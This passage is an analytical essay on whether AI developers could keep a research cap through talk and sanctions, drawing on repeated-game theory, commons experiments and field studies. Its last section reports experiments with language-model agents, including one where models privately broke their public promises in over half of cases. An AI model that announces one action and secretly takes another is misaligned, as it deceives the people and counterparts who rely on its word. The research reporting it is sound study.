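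When companies deal with each other repeatedly, even a prisoner's dilemma can have more than one equilibrium, and talk can help them choose between these. If δ is 0.8, A can propose that both play the grim trigger, and the proposal is self-committing because neither gains by departing from it first. But it isn't self-signalling, because A would gain from making the proposal even if it meant to cheat. If the companies are now racing, each earns 1 a quarter, and by cheating straight away A would earn 5 for one quarter before going back to 1. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that agree to restrict their output.

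In a footnote, they add that the proposal would become self-signalling if a party that cheated ended up sufficiently worse off than if there had never been a deal. With the base payoffs, an insincere proposal gains 4, so a one-off penalty in the following quarter would have to exceed 4/δ, or 5 at a δ of 0.8. At that δ, the grim trigger already deters cheating without any penalty, as long as each party believes that the other will play it. The penalty would instead stop developers from making promises they don't intend to keep. Sanctions can therefore make talk more informative, as well as replace it where it fails.

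### When the parties can talk after a breach

The grim trigger requires both developers to race for ever after a single breach. Suppose B cheats in the spring, apologises in the summer and proposes that they both go back to the cap. Each gets 3 a quarter if A accepts and 1 if A refuses, so A has good reason to accept. But if B expects to be forgiven, it has little reason not to cheat again. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that people who negotiated a good outcome at the start will also negotiate their way out of a bad one later, so threats that hurt both sides are hard to believe.

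An agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the parties never reach a point, even after a breach, where both would rather switch to another part of the same agreement. The grim trigger fails this test because, once the race has begun, both parties would rather return to the opening phase.

An agreement can pass if the punishment hurts only the party that cheated. Suppose that after B breaches the agreement, it must keep the cap for one quarter while A exceeds it, and then both return to the cap. A gets 5 in that quarter instead of 3, so it has no reason to let B off. B gets 0 instead of 3. By cheating, B therefore gains 2 now but loses 3 next quarter, which is enough to deter it when δ is at least two thirds. B will also accept the punishment at that δ, because if it refused, it would gain 1 now but restart the punishment and lose 3δ, or at least 2, next quarter.

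Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that sufficiently patient parties can find an efficient agreement that survives renegotiation in almost any two-player game. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found a faulty step in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs, but repaired it with only slightly stricter conditions. So the ability to forgive doesn't make a limit impossible, but it does rule out the simplest threat. The threat that replaces it would be awkward for AI developers, because the injured company would answer one breach of the cap with another, and everyone outside the agreement would bear the extra danger. A company that had used its breach to gain a decisive lead would also have no reason to hold back for a quarter.

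Several other results suggest that forgiveness is less corrosive than it looks:

- With more than two parties, renegotiation does not weaken punishment by the group at all as long as everyone sees the breach, according to Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*.
- A breach also changes what others expect of the party that committed it, which Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, makes the basis of a theory of non-binding agreements. A might refuse B's apology simply because it no longer believes B.
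- In an experiment on collusion, Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found that the chance to renegotiate made people collude more. An earlier draft by Cooper and Kuhn suggests that it gave them a cheap and effective way to punish each other.

In the same experiment, a credible threat to punish cheating, made before play began, increased collusion more than any other message, though promises also helped. Two developers that only promise to keep the limits are therefore leaving out the most useful message, a credible threat to respond if the other breaks them.

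AI developers could also make it harder to forgive a breach. In *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, McCutcheon (1997) argues that a law against meeting to fix prices may help the firms it targets if it makes meetings moderately costly. Firms will pay that cost once to set up a profitable deal, but perhaps not again to excuse a firm that cheated. AI developers could create a similar obstacle by requiring several months' notice, or every party's consent, before anyone may waive the response to a breach.

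### Comparing notes when nobody can see clearly

The threats described so far depend on A knowing that B has cheated. If each developer has only its own uncertain signs of what the other is doing, A may suspect B without B knowing it, and they can't coordinate a response. Talk can help because both developers hear the reports they exchange, so they can use them to coordinate. Two 1998 papers, Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* and Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, showed that patient parties who report what they have seen to each other can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes, under certain conditions on what they observe.

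The difficulty is giving each party a reason to report honestly. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, solve this for two firms that can secretly cut their prices and see only their own sales. When both keep their prices up, their sales tend to rise and fall together. When one cuts its price, it can infer less about the other's sales from its own. Both firms report their sales, and continued collusion depends on the reports agreeing. An honest firm can report its true sales, but a firm that has cut its price has trouble matching its rival's report because it has to guess what that report will be.

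A rough calculation with the base payoffs shows how much this can achieve. It assumes that δ is 0.9, that reports agree 90% of the time if both parties comply and 50% of the time if one has cheated, and that any disagreement starts a permanent race. It also treats the payoffs as averages, so one bad quarter doesn't reveal a breach. Keeping the agreement is worth about 20.5 to each party and cheating once about 18.7, so neither wants to cheat. Cheating would become the better choice if a cheating party could match its rival's report more than about 69% of the time.

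With perfect observation, the agreement would be worth 30. False alarms account for the difference, and they also bring back the problem of forgiveness in a more acute form. If both developers comply because the system deters cheating, both can work out that any disagreement between their reports is a false alarm. They would then have good reason to overlook it, but if they always did, the reports would no longer deter cheating.

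The method also needs a signal that a breach would change and that the cheating company cannot predict. Sales might provide one for a limit on deployment, since a company that secretly served a better model would draw customers from its rival. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a cap on internal research. Companies' reports of their own compute would not work, because a company that exceeded the cap would know the permitted figure and could report it.

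### Why people keep promises, and whether a company would

Standard theory predicts that talk makes no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people lie less than game theory predicts, and that when the stakes are moderate, people treat the prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt, wanting to cooperate if the other player does. With the base payoffs, breaking a promise would have to feel like a loss of more than 2 to make defecting against a cooperator (T) worse than mutual cooperation (R). A person may well feel that much discomfort when a few dollars are at stake. The stakes for an AI developer are far larger, and there is no reason to think that its managers' discomfort grows in proportion.

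One source of this discomfort is guilt at disappointing someone. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let one player trust a second, who could then give up $4 to give the first a good chance of $12, or keep the money and leave the first with nothing. The $12 sometimes failed to arrive even when the second player gave up the $4, so a first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether it was bad luck. When the second players could send a message beforehand, the share who gave up the $4 rose from under half to about two thirds. Those who thought their partner expected more of them were also more likely to give it up.

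That is encouraging for a limit whose breaches are hard to see, because nobody could have caught these people. But people feel guilty about disappointing others' expectations, and a company's managers face several sets of them. A chief executive who has promised a rival to hold back may also have led investors to expect rapid growth, so keeping the promise would disappoint the people who appoint the board.

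People might instead dislike breaking their own word, whatever the other person expects. To separate the two explanations, Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) had pairs exchange messages, then secretly gave some of the decision-makers a new partner. The new partner had often received a promise from someone else, and so had much the same expectations. People were more generous when they had made the promise themselves, and felt much less bound by someone else's promise.

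This result is the more worrying one for a company, because the executive who makes a two-year pledge may leave after one. The successor, like Vanberg's re-matched players, then faces a rival who relies on someone else's promise. A company can reduce the problem by having every new chief executive and director renew the pledge in their own name. It can also ask for the same pledge from the researchers who would have to carry out a secret training run. If they then refused to work on the run, their refusal would hurt the company, and the pledge would start to work like a sanction.

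Discussion also makes people feel that they belong to the same group. In *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) divided people into two groups at random and found that talking within a group made its members more willing to give up money for each other, but not for the other group. Promises predicted what people did only where everyone in the group had made one. Safety researchers at rival companies may share this loyalty, since many have worked together, but the companies' investors were not part of the conversation. The loyalty may also not extend to outsiders, so that two developers who trust each other become keener to stay ahead of a third that never joined the talks.

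Finally, talk lets the parties agree on what each must do. This depends less on conscience, because a party often can't tell whether it is complying until someone has settled its share. Suppose company A has 100 units of compute and company B has 50. If each may use 20% of its compute for capability research, A gets 20 units and B gets 10, while an equal cap would allow each 15. Both companies might prefer either rule to a race, but A will argue for the first and B for the second. Farrell and Rabin warn that such disputes can use up much of what the parties stood to gain. They also cite a result that, with enough rounds of talk, each party should do at least as well as under the other's favourite equilibrium, since at worst it can give in and let the other choose.

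An agreed share can outlast the people who negotiated it, because a new board can read the formula and an auditor can check it. It is less likely to outlast a large change in the companies. If B's compute grows to 200 units while A's stays at 100, the percentage rule allows B 40 units and A 20, and A can then call the rule unfair for the same reason B could at the start.

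## Commons experiments that compare talk with sanctions

People who share a common pool in a laboratory face much the same temptation as the two developers in the opening case. Each person earns more by taking more, but everyone earns less as the total rises. The experimenter decides whether they may talk, fine each other, or do both. If they know when the game will end and care only about their own earnings, neither talk nor fines should change how much they take, because breaking a promise carries no penalty and paying to fine someone else only loses money. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested both predictions in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, whose title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

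### Eight people and two markets

In each round, eight people receive tokens and divide them between two markets. One pays a fixed 5 cents a token. The other is the commons, which pays out 23X − 0.25X² cents in total if the group puts in X tokens. The members share this in proportion to the tokens each put in. A token in the commons therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents, so each added token lowers the return on all the others.

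Compared with leaving everything in the safe market, the group gains

18X − 0.25X² = 324 − 0.25(X − 36)².

The group gains the most, 324 cents a round, when its members put in 36 tokens in total. But a selfish member keeps adding tokens as long as the next one brings them more than 5 cents, regardless of how much the others lose. When all eight do this, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64 and a gain of 128 cents, just under 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain is zero. The yields below are percentages of the 324 cents, and net yield is the yield minus the cost of any fines.

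Ostrom and colleagues gave members either 10 or 25 tokens a round. A selfish player should put in 8 tokens either way, but cheating pays much better with 25. Suppose all eight members agree to put in 4 tokens each, which gains each of them 40 cents. With 10 tokens, a member who breaks the agreement does best to put in all 10, which gains that member 85 cents and cuts everyone else to 34. With 25 tokens, the best choice is to put in 22, which gains the cheat 121 cents and cuts everyone else to 22. The larger endowment therefore raises T, the payoff from defecting alone, and lowers S, the payoff from restraint while someone else defects. R, the payoff from mutual restraint, stays at 40 cents, and P, the payoff from mutual defection, stays at 16.

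AI developers are probably more like the players with 25 tokens. The agreed 4 tokens are 40% of a 10-token endowment but only 16% of a 25-token one. In Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, a company would put 20% of its compute into capability research, which leaves it a lot of compute it could use to break the limit.

### What the groups earned

The yields in this table come from a later summary of the experiments, Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

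| | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | Close to 100% | 62% |
| Fines without talk | Not tested | 39%, but the cost of the fines cancelled the gain |
| One discussion, then a system of fines set by the experimenters | Not tested | 85% before costs, 69% after |
| Discussion, but no agreement on fines | Not tested | 56% |
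| Discussion, then fines the group chose | Not tested | 93% |

Silent groups with 10 tokens earned about what theory predicts, although individual players rarely put the predicted 8 tokens into the commons. Many players told the experimenters that they put in more when the last round had paid over 5 cents a token and less when it had paid under 5, so the group's total kept rising and falling. Silent groups with 25 tokens would have earned slightly more if they had put nothing into the commons.

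The groups allowed to talk played their first ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they left their computers and discussed face to face what to do, then went back and chose in private. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, so anyone who cheated stayed anonymous. Even so, players with 10 tokens put in more than the agreed amount on only 19 of 368 occasions (5%). Players with 25 tokens did so 13% of the time.

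Talk raised the yield by a similar amount in both games, about 63 points with 10 tokens and 65 with 25. But with 25 tokens, groups still missed more than a third of the possible gain, partly because each breach did more harm. In the worked example, a single cheat costs every other member 6 cents with 10 tokens and 18 cents with 25. For anyone designing a limit on AI, the most useful result in the table is that unenforced talk nearly solved the problem when the temptation was moderate, but fell well short when people had a lot of spare capacity to cheat with.

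Ostrom and colleagues tested fines only with 25 tokens, where cheating was worse. Each player could now see what every other player had put in, and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from someone. Players paid often, although theory predicts that nobody will, and they paid more often when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. They mostly fined the heaviest users. A few fines looked like "blind revenge", in which players who had been fined then fined light users, whom they suspected of having fined them. The yield rose to 39%, but the fees and fines cancelled the gain. Without talk, a player who is fined knows that someone is annoyed but has no agreed amount to return to.

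Groups that had one discussion followed by the same kind of fines earned 85%, or 69% after costs. That net yield is only 7 points higher than in groups that talked before every round, and yields varied a lot among those groups, so the difference may mean little. The fines seem to have made up for the lack of later discussions.

In the last version, Ostrom and colleagues brought back people who had already played with fines and let them decide whether to have fines, how large to make them, and how much each member should put in. Four of the six groups adopted an agreement with fines of between 10 cents and a dollar. They earned 93% of the maximum possible and broke their agreements 4% of the time. The two groups that did not agree on fines earned 56% of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42%.

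Those two groups are the best evidence in this set on what talk achieves when people are strongly tempted to defect and can't keep meeting or punish anyone. The evidence is weak because there were only two such groups. Groups also chose whether to adopt fines, and those that can agree on fines may be ones that would have cooperated anyway. But the two groups' defection rate was 42%, compared with 13% in groups that met before every round, and a gap that large is hard to explain by chance differences in personality alone. Developers who sign a pledge at a summit and then go home are more like the two groups without fines, while a standing forum where someone has to explain last quarter's numbers is more like the repeated discussions.

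### What successful groups talk about

Groups that do well first use the discussion to work out the best total, then divide it among themselves. In later meetings, they scold whoever went over their share.

In the two-market game, any total from 25 to 47 tokens earns at least 90% of the maximum gain, so a group can miscalculate badly and still do well. The best total is 36, or four and a half tokens each, but nobody can put in half a token. If everyone puts in 4, or everyone puts in 5, the group loses only 4 of the maximum 324 cents and has a rule that all eight players can remember. Unequal players would find it much harder to agree on such a rule, as do the two companies arguing over percentage and absolute caps.

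The scolding was sometimes crude. Ostrom gives the example "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", said to a group in which nobody knew who the culprit was. In many cases, scolding was enough to bring the cheat back to the agreed amount. But in the worked example, a player could gain at most 81 cents by cheating in one round, so even a mildly unpleasant scolding could outweigh the gain. The experiments show that disapproval can enforce a limit when the temptation is small, but not how much more effective disapproval becomes as the stakes rise.

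Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) report in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* that an earlier analysis of chat records found no specific content that led to better results. Groups did better when their members took a more equal part in the conversation. This fits with the idea that people are judging each other's intentions as well as working out the numbers, since a silent member gives the others nothing to judge.

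### A commons that can be destroyed

The commons in the two-market game is fully restored every round, but *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, 2010) used one that players can use up. Five players move figures around a 29-by-29 grid on a screen and collect tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens appear only beside existing ones, and faster where there are more of them, so a cleared grid stays empty. The grid starts with 210 tokens. A group that collects everything right away gets little more than that in a four-minute period, while a group that keeps the grid half full until near the end and then collects the rest can get about 665.

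The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups, and each group played six periods. In three of them, depending on the treatment, players could exchange text messages beforehand, punish each other during play, or do both. In the other three they could do neither, and half of the treatments began with these periods. A player who punished another gave up one token, and the target lost two.

Groups that could neither talk nor punish cleared the grid of tokens in about 90 seconds, and with practice they did it faster the second and third times. Groups that were then allowed to talk collected significantly more, often by agreeing that nobody would take tokens for a set time. In five groups that Janssen and colleagues describe, the average harvest rose from 271 tokens a period without talk to 480 with it, about 72% of the best possible. Their harvest was still rising at the end, reaching 520 in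 the last period.

Groups that could not talk did worse once they could punish, harvesting significantly less than before, even though the average of three punishments a period would directly destroy only nine tokens. Practice may have caused some of the decline, since groups were already clearing the grid faster each time and none played all six periods without talk or punishment. Either way, punishment did not stop the race to harvest. People who could not talk said that fear of retaliation made them reluctant to punish, and they had some reason to fear it, since punished players retaliated 13% of the time. When groups could talk, punished players retaliated 9% of the time, and players mostly punished people for breaking an agreement.

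Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested talk and punishment with a shared resource where returns change with the total, as in the two-market game. Punishment did not raise cooperation or yield, even when people could also talk, and talk worked so well that punishment was unnecessary. They point out that punishment had succeeded earlier in games with linear payoffs, where every unit a member contributes brings the group the same return.

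The difference matters because in a linear game the group does best when everyone contributes everything, so anyone who gives less is visibly at fault. In a commons, the best total use is somewhere between none and the maximum, and members have to agree on that level before they can tell a fair share from overuse. A cap on AI research poses the same problem unless it stops the research altogether, so developers would have to settle on a figure before they could blame anyone for exceeding it.

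That explains why fines fail without talk, but not why Cason and Gangadharan found no benefit from adding them to talk when Ostrom's groups apparently gained some. Perhaps fines help only when talk leaves room for improvement. Where people already keep their agreements, fines can only cost them money. Ostrom's players with 25 tokens, however, missed over a third of the possible gain even when they met before every round. If this is right, talk has to come first in both sets of results, and the value of sanctions depends on how strongly people are still tempted to break their agreements. This explanation is plausible but not established, because no single experiment here varied temptation, talk and fines together.

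### The same comparison with a shared fund

Many more experiments use a public-goods game, in which people contribute to a fund instead of taking from a pool. In a typical version, each of four players has 10 tokens, and every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 but raises the group's total by 0.6. Each player earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others do, but all four would be better off if everyone contributed everything.

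*Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2006) compared several forms of talk in a game like this. Face-to-face discussion raised contributions close to the maximum. An anonymous chat room did almost as well, although players could not see or hear each other. When players could only send each other numbers through the computer, there was no overall benefit. Punishment raised contributions, but because of its cost it did little to raise players' earnings.

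The numbers-only result should concern AI developers, because publishing a compute figure every quarter is more like exchanging numbers than talking in the chat room. Companies can't explain their decisions, answer questions or respond to complaints through a figure alone. The comparison is imperfect, since players sent numbers about what they might do, whereas audited disclosures cover what a company has done. Still, disclosures would probably help more if the companies also had to discuss them.

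Two meta-analyses pool results like these. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally 1995) covers experiments from 1958 to 1992. Discussion raised the rate of cooperation by about 45 percentage points in one-off games, and by about 40 points in repeated games where people could talk before each round. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the cooperation rate by the seventh game was 35 points higher in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium than in games where it could not. Talk among strangers therefore raises cooperation about as much as favourable incentives do.

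*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combines 45 estimates and reports that talk raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average (d = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, someone who has talked will cooperate more than someone who hasn't about 76 times in 100, compared with 50 if talk had no effect. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21, or about 80 times in 100) than for written messages (d = 0.46, or about 63 times in 100). The chat-room results suggest that this gap is due less to seeing faces than to how freely people can write to each other, since a short note or a fixed message leaves little room for bargaining or reproach.

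Talk also had a larger effect in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for a limit among ten or twenty developers. But large groups that can't talk may simply cooperate very little and so have more room to improve, and a larger effect doesn't mean they end up cooperating more than small groups. The averages also mix games with very different temptations, and the comparison of 10 and 25 tokens suggests that temptation matters most here.

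### Rules people voted for and rules they were given

In Ostrom's experiment, groups that chose their own fines did best, but this result doesn't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the fines. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, varied voting and fines separately. They put 160 students into 40 groups of four, which harvested from a shared pool under a conservation rule. Some groups voted on the rule and others had it imposed on them, and within each kind only some groups could enforce it with fines. Later, the researchers removed the power to fine.

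The ability to fine members increased cooperation in groups that had voted on their rule but reduced it in groups whose rule was imposed. Groups with both a vote and fines cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after the fines ended. Groups with fines but no vote cooperated least, and they cooperated even less once the fines ended. In a questionnaire, members of groups with both were the most likely to describe the process as fair and themselves as secure, and they felt closer to each other. The researchers think these attitudes led people to accept the rule as their own.

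When groups voted on a rule but could not impose fines, people who had voted against the winning rule plundered the pool. DeCaro and colleagues cite several earlier experiments with the same problem. Two developers can avoid it because each can refuse to sign. But if ten developers chose a cap by majority vote, the outvoted ones would tend to be those with the most to gain from speed, and therefore the most dangerous to leave unpoliced.

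Prior trust also seems to matter. DeCaro and colleagues describe a commons experiment in southern Africa in which sanctions for rule-breakers reduced cooperation in Namibian groups, whose members trusted each other more at the outset. The sanctions increased cooperation in South African groups, whose members trusted each other less, especially if they had voted unanimously for the sanctions. Relations between the leading AI companies look more like those in the South African groups, which is a reason to expect that sanctions the companies had agreed to would help rather than offend them.

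Parties who begin with talk alone may be slow to add sanctions later. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 288 students started with neither talk nor sanctions, with both, or with sanctions but no talk, which the researchers meant to simulate regulatory abuse. Groups from the first two conditions soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, but those agreements kept them from finding out how sanctions could help them do better. Groups that started with sanctions but no talk tended to give up on sanctions or build crude ones, unless someone prompted them to discuss whether and why to use them. With that prompting, they built coordinated sanctions and cooperated more.

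A talk-only limit on AI could get stuck in the same way. If it holds reasonably well while models have modest capabilities, companies will see little need to design penalties, and may have none ready when the gains from breaking the limit grow. They could avoid this by agreeing on penalties at the start, including ones they do not expect to use.

### When the talking stops, or someone keeps cheating

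On Janssen's grid, groups that talked for three periods and then lost the ability to talk did not earn significantly less in the next three. This suggests that talking had given them an understanding or a habit that lasted after the talking stopped. The result differs sharply from that of Ostrom's two groups that agreed on no fines. Temptation may again help explain the difference, and so may visibility, since players on the grid could watch each other's figures move and see at once if someone started early.

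Groups that could both talk and punish earned less once they lost both, but only if they had used punishment. Janssen infers that punishment eroded the agreements. Another explanation may be that groups with a determined cheat had more occasion to punish, and still had that cheat when punishment stopped. In the voting experiment, groups that had chosen their rule kept cooperating after their fines ended, so an agreement can survive the loss of sanctions.

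These agreements only had to last for three four-minute periods, among the people who had just made them. Nobody was replaced and no rival joined partway through. A two-year cap would have to survive staff turnover and new entrants, and none of these experiments measured how long an agreement lasts under those conditions.

Most cheating in the experiments was occasional, and a rebuke often ended it. The payoffs of the two-market game suggest how persistent cheating would affect the other members. The table shows how many cents each loyal member would gain if some members always took whatever earned them most and the loyal ones put in 4 tokens each.

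| Persistent cheats among the eight | Loyal member's gain, 10 tokens each | Loyal member's gain, 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| One | 34 | 22 |
| Two | 28 | 16 |
| Three | 22 | 13 |

If everybody acts selfishly, each member gains 16 cents. With 25 tokens, two cheats out of eight are therefore enough to leave loyal members no better off than this. With 10 tokens, it takes four cheats. Cooperation in real groups would probably break down sooner, because each loyal member could also do better by joining the cheats. An agreement between two developers has no such margin, since one persistent cheat is half the membership.

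According to Ostrom, when someone broke an agreement in these experiments, the other members became indignant, scolded the cheat and used fines even more than was good for them, but they did not abandon restraint for ever. By contrast, the grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently after one breach, was one of the three common strategies in the two-person games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. In a group of eight, abandoning restraint punishes the seven members who kept the agreement along with the cheat, while a fine can single out the person responsible. A limit among several developers would need a similarly targeted penalty, such as withdrawing chips or shared research from the one that broke it.

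### From students to fisheries and companies

Most of these players were students. In the experiments by Janssen and colleagues, their average age was 19 and they earned about $17 for an hour, including $5 for showing up. It is fair to ask whether the results apply to fishing villages, let alone AI companies. The answer differs between findings, because researchers have also run commons experiments with people who live from shared resources (Mestelman 2014, *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*) and have studied many real commons directly.

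The best-supported finding is that users can restrain themselves when they make and enforce their own rules. Ostrom reviews studies of irrigation systems, forests and fisheries where local people have done this for long periods. A study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that those farmers built and ran themselves from mud, stones and sticks had higher yields than modern concrete systems run by national agencies. Where governments took over forests that villagers had managed, overuse often followed because officials lacked the money and staff to monitor them. These comparisons are not experiments, and researchers may be more likely to write up a commons that survived. But the pattern is consistent with laboratory experiments, where imposed rules worked poorly.

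Field studies give much less support to talk alone. Ostrom observes that in most real commons, the users also have some way of punishing people who break the rules. Field studies therefore mostly show what talk achieves when backed by sanctions, and they offer no clear counterpart to the nearly perfect yields of the 10-token groups, which had no sanctions beyond a scolding. The field studies described here also don't show that agreements last after people stop meeting. Ostrom argued that enforcement need not come from outside the community, so her work is not proof that communities manage without it.

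Short games may have made sanctions look worse than they are, so the games' length is a weaker objection than it seems. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared public-goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment left people no better off in the short games because they spent so much on it early. In the 50-round games, the threat of punishment eventually was usually enough to keep people contributing, and groups with punishment earned more than groups without it. A developer considering an inspectorate should therefore not judge it by its first-year cost.

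Visibility is the more serious problem. Players in the two-market game learned the exact total after every round, and players on the grid could normally watch each other harvest. Janssen and colleagues tested versions of the grid game in which some players could see only six squares around them and some had to stop harvesting to type. Talk still helped in every version. Having to stop harvesting reduced the benefit significantly, while the narrower view made no significant difference between groups that talked in the same way. That is reassuring, but earlier experiments by Janssen found that talk worked less well when people had limited information, and even a player with a narrow view soon notices when there is nothing left to harvest.

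People who share real commons often choose rules that make breaches easy to see. Lobster fishers in Maine hold permanent spots in a bay, so an unfamiliar pot in someone's spot is evidence of a breach. Some irrigators take water at fixed hours, so a farmer whose channel is dry at his hour knows that someone else has taken more than their share. In parts of the Alps, villagers cut trees only on a set day, so anyone cutting on another day is breaking the rule. Developers could also choose a limit because breaches of it are easy to see, even if another limit would match the danger more exactly. For example, a ban on running a certain class of chips during agreed weeks would be a clumsy way to slow research, but it would be easier to check than a limit set as a percentage of compute.

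The difference in stakes is the hardest part of the objection to answer. In the laboratory, nobody loses a business by keeping a promise, and participants who ruin a grid get a new one with 210 tokens four minutes later. Fishers and farmers do depend on a commons for their living, so the field evidence for rules with sanctions carries more weight than the student experiments. But no experiment or field study described here involves a breach that could permanently decide who wins a competition.

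## The same experiments with language-model agents

A developer may one day ask an AI agent to negotiate a cap with a rival's agent, or to schedule training runs to keep the company within one. Experiments in which language models play commons and promise games bear directly on how such agents would behave. They are much weaker evidence about companies, because a model in a game has no investors or staff and cannot spend the points it earns. Models also play differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model in a ten-round public-goods game. Average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every model size, while people's fell by about 0.9 tokens a round.

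This line of work goes back to GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models drew on a shared resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models often used too much of it. Models in GovSim could not pay to punish each other, an option that later experiments added.

### Talk and punishment between models

Talk between models works very well when they want the same outcome, as in a stag hunt, but this is the easier case for talk. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different open models play a stag hunt. The models never cooperated without messages, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send one word beforehand. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern.

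The researchers then used a ten-round public-goods game with punishment, which resembles a cap more closely because each agent can gain by holding back its contribution.

| The fund multiplies contributions by | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but cut payoffs by 31%. The extra contributions should have raised earnings by about 11%, so punishment apparently destroyed much more than they added. Madmoun and Lahlou think agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. People did better in Ostrom's two-market game, where groups that talked once and then used fines still had a net gain after paying for them.

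The result with a multiplier of 4 is less encouraging than it looks. If four players share the fund equally, players get back the full value of each token they contribute, so they lose nothing by contributing and the game barely tests restraint. Full contributions should also have raised earnings by about half, but they rose by only 5%. Punishment might explain the difference, although it would be odd for agents to punish each other when everyone contributes everything.

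Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach agents to cooperate. The agents played a series of simpler games, then another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote strategic lessons that the researchers added to the agents' prompts. Agents that took the full course earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27% less than the 211.7 that agents earned with no preparation. The early games were short prisoner's dilemmas in which defection pays, and the agents applied that lesson to a longer game where cooperation could have worked. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", payoffs rose to 251.1. The text added to the prompts therefore changed payoffs by more than the messages had. A company that briefs its negotiating agent on the history of failed pledges could make it similarly pessimistic about cooperation.

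Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether models would choose to have sanctions. Seven agents played for 15 rounds and could not talk to each other. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one. In the human experiment they adapted, about 93% of people ended up in the group with sanctions, and the average contribution was 18.3 tokens.

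| Model | Choices of the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 |

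The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases, and o1-preview did so in 51%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, but across the three o3-mini settings, more reasoning went with higher contributions and lower payoffs. At the highest setting, agents earned less than the 40 tokens a round they would have had if no one had contributed.

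The table is also weak evidence that sanctions work on the more cooperative models. GPT-4o almost never punished, and Llama punished about six times for every hundred rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. These models might have contributed just as much without the threat of punishment.

Teo tested this more directly by running the same game with and without punishment. In the human studies Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the Qwen models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Punishment had less room to raise contributions in the models, which gave 8.0 to 15.6 tokens in the last round without it. But with punishment they gave only 7.5 to 13.6 tokens, less than the 15.2 that people gave.

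One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. The evidence comes from a single-author working draft about one family of fairly small models, and Teo's software recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment. Stronger agents may well punish more sensibly, but developers that want agents to enforce a limit still have reason to set the penalty and its target in advance instead of leaving both to the agents' judgement.

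### Broken promises and steadier play

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep public promises. The researchers told each of nine models what it and the other players had announced, then asked it to choose its real action in private. Across six one-round games, the models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

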